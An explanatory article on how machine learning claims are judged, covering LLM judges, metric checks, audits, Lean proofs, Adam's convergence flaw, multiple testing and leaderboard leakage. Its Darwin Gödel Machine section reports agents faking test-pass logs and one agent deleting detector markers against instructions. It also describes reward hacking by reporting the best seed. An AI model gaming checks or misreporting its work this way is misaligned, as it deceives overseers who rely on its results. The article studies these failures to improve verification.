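# How language models and automated checks judge machine learning results that cannot be formally verified

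## What is being judged and how

Machine learning research consists largely of claims that some change to a model or its training is an improvement. A typical claim is that a change to the optimizer makes training 1% faster. The optimizer is the rule a training program uses to adjust a neural network's parameters after each batch of data. The parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and papers on new optimizers usually compare against it.

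People used to make all such claims, and other people judged them, mostly by reading the paper. Claims now also come from research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, write code, run experiments and report the results by themselves. A group of agents can produce claims faster than reviewers can read them. Automated checks now do part of the judging.

A claimed improvement of about 1% is realistic. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on eight GPUs. According to *Aster* (2026), the first three AI systems to improve the record shortened it by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. The largest gain reduced the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds.

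The claim being judged is a speedup, which *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) defines as the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the amount the new method needs. The baseline is the existing method used for comparison, here the training program with its old optimizer. If the baseline takes 100 seconds and the new version takes 99, the speedup is 100/99, or about 1.01. The resource can also be training steps, tokens of text or arithmetic operations. The target can be a final loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts; lower is better), an intermediate loss or a score on some other task. Each choice gives a different claim. For example, an optimizer that needs fewer steps can still take longer if each step requires more computation.

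### What makes an improvement genuine

An improvement is genuine if it still helps when retested on new data, with new random seeds and, if the claim covers them, on other models or at other scales. For the 1% claim, this means that the effect is real, the change causes it, the comparison is fair, and the gain carries over to the setting the claim names.

A measured improvement may be due to chance. A training program sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the data at random, and the random seed is the number that fixes those random choices. The same program ends at slightly different losses with different seeds, so a lucky seed can produce a 1% gain from a change that does nothing. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined run logs from agents working on the speedrun, which are the full records of their commands, outputs and notes. Re-running one unchanged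 configuration moved the loss by more than most of the agents' changes did. Of the experiments that the agents read as improvements, 16% truly beat the best result so far.

A real improvement may not come from the change credited with it. If the faster program contains both a new optimizer and a slightly different network, its time doesn't show which of them helped. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* that the speedrun allows such combined changes. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, fixes the model and hardware and lets a contestant supply only five functions, for things such as the parameter update and the choice of data. Even with these restrictions, the top-ranked algorithm reached the target on different sets of tasks depending on whether it was written in the PyTorch or JAX framework.

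A fair comparison between optimizers depends mostly on tuning. Each optimizer has settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and researchers find good values by trying many. If they tune the new optimizer carefully but leave the old one at its defaults, the result reflects the difference in tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took an AdamW recipe that many papers had used as their baseline and tuned only its learning rate. This made training up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, as large a gain as had been claimed for most of the new optimizers. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer in their study made training more than 1.4 times as fast.

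Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), no alternative beat an equally well-tuned AdamW on two of the tasks, but two alternatives kept a clear lead on a language task. The bias can also work against the new method. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that simply copying AdamW's settings to another optimizer may put that optimizer at a disadvantage.

The last condition depends on how much the claim covers, so "1% faster on this network" meets it more easily than "1% faster for language models". Two results on optimizers could not have been predicted from a small experiment. Wen and colleagues found that the speedup from the best optimizers fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), however, describes a modified optimizer that kept a speedup of 20–30% at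 1.2 billion parameters and whose lead grew during training.

### Why there is usually no proof

Formal verification means proving a claim in a form that a computer program, such as the proof checker Lean, can confirm step by step. The 1% claim is hard to prove this way because it concerns what a particular network does after training on a particular body of text, and no known theory derives that behaviour from the optimizer's rule. A proof also requires an exact statement of the claim. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves bounds on how well a network performs, but over a stated probability distribution of inputs, and nobody can write down the distribution of text on the web.

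Parts of an algorithm may still be provable. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a large model accepts or corrects it. Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved in *AutoAssumption* that the output of several such methods exactly follows the large model's distribution, but they had to measure how much time the methods save.

### Three automated checks

A language model judge reads the text of a piece of research and returns a verdict or a score. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built one by giving two models a rubric (written grading instructions for qualities such as clarity, novelty and soundness) and averaging their scores. The judge agreed with human reviewers about as much as two humans agreed with each other.

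A judge that reads only the paper on the 1% claim can notice that the experiment used a single seed, that the baseline's settings are missing, or that the conclusion covers language models in general when the test used one small network. It cannot tell whether any run was actually timed at 99 seconds. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), an automated evaluator that could read and run the code agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgments about 30 research projects. Agreement fell to about 45% when the evaluator had no access to the code or did not run it. These restricted versions failed work too often, so a lack of evidence does not always make a judge lenient. The experts were three of the study's own authors, and only one judged each project, so the figures are approximate.

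A metric check is a script that runs the proposed method and measures its score. To test a claim that a new optimizer is 1% faster, the script trains the network with each optimizer on the same machine, preferably over several seeds, and compares how many seconds each takes to reach the target score. AlgoPerf does this on nine tasks, and a method gets credit for a task only if it reaches the target within the time budget. *rTaste* (2026) describes a lighter version, which reruns an agent's own code on a new machine after deleting its saved results. This catches a program that reads back a saved score, but not one that has the score written into its code.

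A score's meaning depends on the data used to compute it. Developers use training data to adjust the network's parameters, validation data to guide their choices during development, and test data to measure the finished network. In the example, the researcher trains the network on one collection of web pages, picks the learning rate by the loss on a second, and makes the final comparison on a third. Held-out data, such as pages that a contest's organisers never publish, are kept from the developer and used only for testing. A test set no longer serves as held-out data once developers start choosing between methods by their scores on it.

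A metric check repeated over enough seeds can show that an effect is real. It is much weaker evidence of how the score was obtained, because a script can measure a score correctly even when the score comes from reward hacking or benchmark gaming. Reward hacking is raising the measured score by exploiting the measurement instead of doing the task, as when an agent runs the same program under twenty seeds and reports the fastest run. Benchmark gaming is tuning a method or model to a particular public test so that its score overstates its general ability. For example, someone might fit an optimizer's settings to the speedrun's one network and short run, and the optimizer then loses to AdamW everywhere else.

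**Comparing the text with the records.** An audit compares what a paper claims with the code, data and logs behind it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit agents that tried to reproduce published results. The auditor treats the agent's report as unverified, traces each number to the run that produced it, and checks that the run used the right data and scale. If the records leave doubt, it recomputes the score from saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. It gives a grade of zero if the agent copied a number from the original paper or wrote it into the code as a constant. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a similar chain, from the reported value to the output file, the execution record and the script.

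An auditor of the 1% claim would look for the 99 seconds in the run log, count the other runs the paper leaves out, and check in the code whether the old optimizer ran at its default learning rate. Much of the evidence on cause and fairness is found only in these records.

However, an audit needs a correct source. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a simple program that matches every reported number to its source. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and run log all contained the same wrong result. A language model auditor, which can also judge whether a result makes sense, flagged 23 of those 25.

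The records must also exist. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% release code but only 38% release the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

In practice the checks overlap. Chen and colleagues' judge reads the execution log when it grades an experiment, and Bai and colleagues' evaluator reads the report, runs the code and compares the two. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) divides the field more finely, into five families that include review by human experts. Whether a gain carries over is the hardest condition to check from existing material, because the experiment that would settle it may not have been run. Bai and colleagues therefore have an agent test the reported finding on a new model or new data.

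### How a check can be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when a judge approves a result that is not genuine, such as a 1% gain that came from a lucky seed. The opposite error, a false rejection, fails a genuine result. For example, a script may draw an unlucky seed that makes a better optimizer look no faster than the old one.

Recall is the share of flawed items that a check flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed. Dong had a language model auditor read 110 flawed programs and 150 correct ones eight times each. It flagged 33 of the flawed programs and 24 of the correct ones at least once, giving a recall of 30% (33 of 110) and a precision of 58% (33 of 57). Salunkhe and colleagues report their auditor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Measured against human graders, the auditor scored 0.82 at identifying successful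 reproductions, rather than flawed items.

Recall alone can mislead, since a check that flags everything has perfect recall. In another of Dong's experiments, on scientific code, the auditor first flagged 87.7% of the flawed programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. A task description that focused on the single step under review lowered these rates to 72.8% and 36.0%, which made the auditor considerably more useful despite its lower recall.

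The base rate is the share of submitted claims that are genuine, measured before any check is applied. If the speedrun agents that Shi and colleagues studied had submitted every change they thought was an improvement, the base rate would have been 16%. In a chip-design task it would have been 29%. At rates this low, even a fairly accurate check can let through more false results than genuine ones.

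### Why the question matters now

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on optimization theory and several physical sciences with no scientific ideas of their own to start from. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

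Developers now also use scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a training program makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which the score was the time NanoGPT took to reach its target loss. If a check accepts a false result during training, the model learns to produce more like it. Language model judges carry the same risk. Ding and colleagues observe that when developers train a paper-writing system against an automated reviewer, they optimize the system for the reviewer's biases.

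False results can also spread without further training. Of the 324 experiments in the speedrun logs that followed up on a claimed improvement, 194 followed up on one that was not real.

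## What a proof can settle and what an experiment can settle

Language model judges, metric checks and audits all leave some doubt about a result. A computer-checked proof leaves much less, but it settles a different kind of question. It shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions in every case they cover, whereas an experiment shows what happened in the cases somebody ran.

### What a proof checker does

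To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem statement and a proof as code. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already accepted. Its yes-or-no verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks, which is why Ding and colleagues count theorem proving as the purest case of research with a built-in check.

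The kernel is software, so it can have bugs, and a bad enough bug would let a false theorem through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in discoveries of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The usual defence is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Lean now ships with four extra kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent, so some trust is still needed. The remaining doubt is small. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people used con-leche to check it. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

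### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement it receives, but someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it means what the paper claims. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is three or more. A natural-looking Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

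That mistake is harmless, because no proof of a false statement will pass. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. If the code covered only cases where a is larger than c, a one-line proof would pass, but it would prove almost nothing about Fermat's theorem.

Reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Lean's human-checked library. The blog's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

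Running the checker can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the same writer to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's computer ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### The October 2026 mathematics release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The repository's notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

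OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code.

The numbers are too small to show that papers with code are more reliable. The three withdrawals trace back to one error, and about 55% of the papers had no code, so an error placed at random would have landed among them more often than not. A better argument for including code is that the checker will reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign, provided that the Lean code covers the step where the sign appears.

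Of 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. Someone who knew only that the paper had Lean code might easily think the conjecture itself had been checked.

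Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, many of the papers still had not been tested for this, though Xena's writer had no reason to expect failures. Leech and colleagues also counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, and they consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

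Even without Lean code, a mathematics paper is easier to check than a paper on a faster optimizer, because the whole argument is on the page and a careful reader can find an error such as a wrong sign.

### The convergence proof of Adam

Theorems about training methods have a second gap, between their assumptions and the conditions in which people use the methods. The best-known example is Adam, the optimizer that AdamW is based on. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in a 2015 paper that now has nearly 250,000 citations.

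Adam works from gradients. The gradient of a parameter is the slope of the loss: how fast the loss rises as the parameter increases. For each parameter x, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of recent squared gradients. At every step it makes the update

new x = x − α · m / √v

where α is the step size. Two settings between 0 and 1, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly m and v forget old gradients. Dividing by √v keeps steps moderate for parameters with large gradients and makes them larger for parameters with small ones.

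Kingma and Ba also gave a proof that Adam converges. Their setting is a repeated game in which, at each step, the algorithm picks a point, then receives that step's loss function and incurs the loss at that point. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss the best fixed point would have incurred. The algorithm converges if regret divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows, so that on average it does as well as the best fixed point.

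Adam's convergence theorem was false. Reddi, Kale and Kumar found the wrong step in its proof and gave a counterexample in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented in 2018). The proof assumed that the effective step size, α/√v, never grows, which is true of ordinary gradient descent with a shrinking α but not of Adam. Adam's v is a moving average, so it falls once a large gradient has faded from it, and the steps get longer again.

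The counterexample has a single parameter x between −1 and 1, and its loss cycles through Cx, −x and −x, where C is larger than 2. The losses in each cycle add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed value of x is −1. Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) ends up at +1, the worst allowed value.

When C = 3, β₂ is 0.1. Once v has settled into its cycle, the gradient of 3 moves x left by about 1.05α, and the two gradients of −1 then move it right by about 0.76α and 0.97α. Each cycle therefore moves x about 0.68α in the wrong direction. Ordinary gradient descent would move x left by 3α and right by 2α, for a net move in the correct direction. Adam fails because the large gradient enters v in the same step that Adam uses it, so dividing by √v removes most of its size. By the next step, most of that gradient's contribution to v has decayed.

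In practice, nobody trains with a β₂ of 0.1; typical values are 0.9 for β₁ and 0.95 or 0.999 for β₂. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for every fixed pair in which β₁ is smaller than √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) points out that the settings used to train BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all meet this condition. It extends the result to every pair of settings, using problems whose slopes never exceed 3, and also to AdamW and the newer optimizer Muon.

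These theorems fix the settings first and then find a problem on which those settings fail. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) fixes the problem first and shows that the original Adam converges on it with suitably chosen settings. The two results are compatible. Choosing settings for a given problem is probably closer to practice, since people tune an optimizer for the network they are training.

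Reddi and colleagues also proposed a corrected variant, AMSGrad. It divides by the largest v seen so far instead of the current one, so the effective step size can't grow and the missing step of the proof holds. The new theorem bounds the regret by roughly the square root of T, so the average regret approaches zero as T grows. It assumes that the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), that the parameters and gradients stay within bounds, and that β₁ decreases over time. Reddi and colleagues note that people typically keep β₁ constant.

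Neural network losses are not convex, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to them. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby. In preliminary experiments by Reddi and colleagues, AMSGrad did about as well as Adam or better on some common problems. Adam still appears to be more widely used, according to Heilman and Mohanty.

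Adam's practical success was no evidence for its theorem, because people could train networks with it for years without testing the one inequality that was wrong. A proof checker would have rejected that inequality. But neither the disproof nor AMSGrad's guarantee showed that Adam trains networks badly or that AMSGrad trains them better. In a paper on a new optimizer, a convergence theorem and a measured speedup are separate claims, and the theorem supports the speedup very little if the experiments don't meet its conditions. Researchers also plant this flaw in papers to test reviewers.

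The theory was still useful in practice. Reddi and colleagues started from failures people had already seen in tasks where only a few batches give large, informative gradients. Their counterexample explains how Adam loses that information and why a large β₂ helps.

### Two designs for a program that improves itself

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that accepts only proved improvements to its own code. It can rewrite any part of that code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and a utility function, which defines the reward it should maximise over its remaining lifetime. While it works on its ordinary task, it also searches through possible proofs. To accept a rewrite, it must prove that switching now has a higher expected utility than keeping the current code, which would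 go on searching and might find something better. This comparison rules out a rewrite that brings a small gain now but blocks a larger one later.

The guarantee depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. If the utility function differs from what its designers wanted, the machine will optimize the function anyway. A formal statement can differ from a paper's claim in the same way. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits the machine in principle. Some true statements cannot be proved from the given axioms, so the machine may have to skip some useful rewrites that it cannot prove useful.

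The practical obstacle is larger, because no known theory would let the machine prove that an optimizer is 1% faster. With sound axioms, it would never accept a false improvement, but it would reject nearly every real one in machine learning. The machine remains a theoretical design.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, has it examine a record of its failures and edit its own code, and runs the changed agent on a set of benchmark tasks. Any changed agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if its score fell, because a later agent may build on it. The edits change the agent's tools and working procedure but not the language model.

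The first agent solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included finer tools for editing files and a routine that generates several solutions and picks the best. Much of the gain remained when the researchers swapped in other language models, a kind of retest that a genuine improvement has to pass. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

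The researchers also reported that some agents gamed their evaluations by producing fake logs of passing tests they had never run. The researchers then gave the system a new goal, to stop agents from inventing such tool use, and scored it with a detector that looked for special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem. It removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing to flag. The researchers could see this because the system kept every version of the code.

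A proof requirement alone would not have prevented this. If the formal goal had been "the detector reports no invented tool use", deleting the markers would provably have achieved it. The advantage of the Gödel machine is that a lucky test run cannot get a rewrite accepted.

### Claims that are partly provable

As with speculative decoding, mathematics can settle part of a claim about faster matrix multiplication, which matters because training a network consists mostly of multiplying matrices. The ordinary method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven. A reader can check it by expanding the seven products and confirming that they combine into the four correct entries. This algebraic identity holds for all matrices, so no experiment could make it more certain. DeepMind's AlphaTensor searches for new methods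 of this kind and, as Ding and colleagues note, accepts only those that are algebraically valid.

The identity also gives an exact operation count, but fewer multiplications need not mean less time. Strassen's method needs 18 additions where the ordinary one needs four, and a real computer also spends time moving numbers in and out of memory, so someone has to time the method to find out whether it is faster. The gap between operation count and running time is wider for results about very large matrices. The October release includes a paper on matrix multiplication with an exponent of at most 9/4, which means that the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly no faster than n^2.25. Such a bound does not specify how large n must be before the method saves time, so the bound alone does not speed up any training run.

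Many claimed speedups are rewrites of a program that should produce the same output as before. If a proof shows that the two programs are equivalent, nobody needs to test whether the faster one produces worse output. Breitner did something similar for Lean's new checkers. He translated con-leche into the programming language Rust with the help of AI, then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. Con-leche's speed, however, has to be measured. According to de Moura, it checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds and executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel does on that library.

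Equivalence is harder to establish for neural network code because computers round numbers. In exact algebra, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but on a computer the last digits can differ. The results of two algebraically equivalent training programs can therefore increasingly differ over thousands of steps. Unless a proof also covers the rounding, researchers still need to compare the final losses.

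The claim that an optimizer is 1% faster can be divided in the same way. Suppose its rule takes 2% more arithmetic per training step but reaches the target loss in 3% fewer steps. The total arithmetic is then 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.989 of the old amount, a saving of 1.1%. An auditor can get the 2% exactly by counting operations in the code, but the 3% comes from training runs and carries statistical error. If the true reduction in steps were 2%, nearly all of the saving would disappear.

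| | Computer-checked proof | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Establishes** | That the formal statement follows from its assumptions, in every case they cover | That a method reached a certain score on particular data, seeds and hardware |
| **Assumes** | The statement matches the claim, its conditions hold in use, and the checker is sound | The code does what the paper describes, the comparison is fair, and the tested cases resemble the intended use |
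| **Costs** | Writing the formal proof, checking the definitions by eye and, for the largest proofs, a very large computer | Repeated training or test runs, up to weeks for one self-improvement run |
| **Misses** | Whether the method is useful where the assumptions fail, as with Adam and AMSGrad on neural networks | Rare or untested cases, lucky results, and scores gained by exploiting the measurement |

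## How chance and repeated testing produce false improvements

The result of an experiment on a training method has two parts:

measured gain = true gain + noise

Noise in a score comes from the random seed, the choice of test examples and, when the score is a running time, the computer. The score from a single test of one change is right on average, because luck raises it as often as it lowers it. But when someone tests many changes and reports only the best, the reported score is too high on average, because the change with the highest score was usually also lucky.

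### The best of 100 useless changes

Suppose a research agent tests 100 changes to an optimizer, running each once, and none of them affects training time. Training time varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4%. The agent has run the baseline often enough to know its average time almost exactly, so the noise in each measured gain comes almost entirely from the run with the change. The largest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these useless changes appears to make training about 1% faster.

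A significance test alone doesn't prevent false improvements when researchers test many changes. At the 1% level, a useless change passes 1% of the time. If researchers test 100 useless changes independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

| Useless changes tried | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one passes at the 1% level |
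|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 15% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that chance affects each change's result independently. If the agent had timed the baseline only once and that run happened to be slow, all 100 changes would look faster.

In practice some changes help and others do harm. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula to this case. If the true effects have a standard deviation of s and the noise has a standard deviation of e, then on average

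winner's true lead = s² / (s² + e²) × winner's measured lead

where both leads are over the average candidate. With s at 0.2% and e at 0.4%, the fraction is 0.2. The best of 100 changes then measures about 1.1% better than the average change and is really about 0.2% better. If the average change slows training by 0.5%, the winner measures 0.6% faster than the baseline but is really 0.3% slower.

### What a retest does

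Running the winner again on fresh seeds removes this bias, because the new noise had no part in choosing the winner. A useless change that seemed to save 1% will save nothing on average when retested, and it will look slower than the baseline in about half of single retests. Averaging four fresh runs reduces the noise from 0.4% to 0.2%. Requiring an average saving of about 0.47% then rejects 99% of useless winners and accepts more than 99% of changes that truly save 1%.

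The average must exclude the original score. If the agent averages that score with one fresh run, a winner with no real benefit still appears to gain about 0.5%. Retesting the top ten and reporting the best of them also reintroduces the selection problem, though in a milder form.

### One update, five different results

Sahu and Pandey (2026) describe in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* how single runs misled them. They gave extra training to a computer-use agent, a model that operates websites from screenshots, to correct particular mistakes. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent never clicked the filter for remote jobs. After an early attempt to train this mistake away, the agent made the correct click in 0 of 14 cases, and they concluded in a draft of their paper that such training could not fix it.

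Sahu and Pandey then repeated the training with five seeds and tested the agent on screens from new sessions. It clicked the filter on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the screens where it should have, compared with 5% before training. The average was 53%, so the training did work, and they withdrew their conclusion. They also withdrew the claim that results improved steadily with more training examples. A single run had shown a rise from 0.47 to 0.82, but the averages over three repetitions fell from 0.44 to 0.25 and then rose to 0.40.

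Sahu and Pandey trained on three separately collected batches of data with eight seeds each, and the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. On the Indeed task, the batch explained 48%, and much of the rest came from differences between runs that neither the seed nor the batch accounted for. Changing only the seed would therefore have made the result look more stable than it was. Drawing several samples from one batch instead of collecting new batches had the same effect. It lowered the measured standard deviation from 0.36 to 0.18, and none of those 24 runs failed almost completely, whereas 3 of 10 runs on new batches did.

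With noise this large, a single comparison can easily give the wrong result. Sahu and Pandey calculate that a true gain of 7.7 percentage points, a size reported in other papers on such agents, would appear as a loss in 33–44% of single-run comparisons. This assumes that those papers' experiments are as noisy as Sahu and Pandey's, which nobody has checked.

The number of runs needed to detect an effect grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect size. With a conventional test that has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the timing example above would require about three runs of each program to detect a 1% gain and about 63 to detect a 0.2% gain. Telling apart two of Sahu and Pandey's noisiest results would take about 46 runs each.

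### Systems that keep whatever scores better

Many AI systems now improve themselves by proposing a change, scoring it on a small test set and keeping it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang measured how reliable the scores in such a loop are. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. Hu and Tang separately scored the instructions on 600 held-out items.

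After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task, but the loops kept recording progress. In a study planned in advance, the final score on a 16-item test set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a published program for optimizing instructions. With 16 validation items, its scores on a task about banking questions implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the gain on held-out items was 1.2. On school mathematics problems, its scores implied a gain of 6.2 points, but the optimized program had become 0.9 points worse. GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so these findings are not evidence against those gains.

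The error did not grow with every round. This may be because a version that wins with a lucky score raises the threshold for later versions, which must beat that score on the same items. Hu and Tang's data fit this explanation, but they did not isolate the cause.

### How scores leak information about held-out data

Choosing the best of many candidates is a manageable problem if someone fixes the whole list before looking at any score. Suppose k methods each have an error rate measured on the same n held-out examples. The chance that any of the k measurements is off by more than ε is at most

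2k · e^(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this guarantees that a single measurement is within 1.4 percentage points of the truth. The margin grows to 2.0 points for 100 methods and 2.5 points for 10,000. Testing more methods widens it only slightly because the exponential factor shrinks quickly as ε grows.

The formula no longer applies if a researcher uses the first score to decide what to try second. This is called adaptive reuse. Each score gives a little information about the held-out examples, and that information can influence later methods even if nobody sees the examples.

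*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses repeated submissions to produce a large false improvement. In a contest whose yes-or-no answers were chosen by coin flips, no method can truly do better than 50%. A contestant submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. After k submissions, the vote's score on the n hidden answers exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), but on any other data the vote is still right only half the time.

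An analyst can also get a misleading score without trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 input variables, none of them related to the answer. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the answer in both the training data and the held-out data, which looks like a sensible precaution. A classifier built from 500 of these variables scored over 63% on the held-out data, although its true accuracy was 50%.

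An earlier paper by the same group, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives bounds on how much data is enough to answer m questions within an error of τ:

- If all the questions are fixed in advance, an amount proportional to log(m)/τ² is enough.
- If each question can depend on earlier answers and the answers are plain averages, the amount can grow in proportion to m in the worst case.
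- If the program that answers adds a little random noise to each average, an amount that grows with √m · log(m)^(3/2) is enough.

Going from 100 questions to 10,000 thus requires twice as much data in the fixed case, up to 100 times as much with plain averages, and about 28 times as much with added noise. Adding noise helps because it hides small accidents of the sample that an analyst could exploit with a later question. The traditional advice to collect fresh data for every new question also multiplies the data required by m.

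### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to run the public ranking of a contest without leaking much. It works with a loss, so lower is better, and a step size η that the organisers choose. Before the first submission, the best loss so far is infinite. For each submission, the program then does the following:

1. It computes the submission's loss on the held-out data.
2. If the loss is lower than the best so far by more than η, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of η, publishes it and records it as the new best.
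3. Otherwise it publishes the old best again, so the contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

For example, if η is 0.01 and the best loss so far is 0.30, a submission with a loss of 0.295 receives a reported loss of 0.30. A submission with a loss of 0.284 receives a reported loss of 0.28, which becomes the new best.

This works because the loss lies between 0 and 1 and each improvement must exceed the step size η, so there can be at most about 1/η improvements, however many submissions arrive. All other answers repeat the previous one, so the number of possible answer sequences is fairly small. Each sequence leads a contestant to one particular next submission, so the organisers can treat all the submissions that could arise as a list fixed in advance and apply the formula for fixed questions.

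With a suitable η, the error of the Ladder's published best score is at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard that returns precise scores, the attack above can produce an error proportional to √(k/n). If n is 10,000 and the number of submissions, k, rises from 100 to 10,000, the ordinary leaderboard's possible error becomes ten times as large, while the Ladder's bound grows by about 10%. However, the Ladder doesn't give contestants accurate scores for submissions that fail to beat the best.

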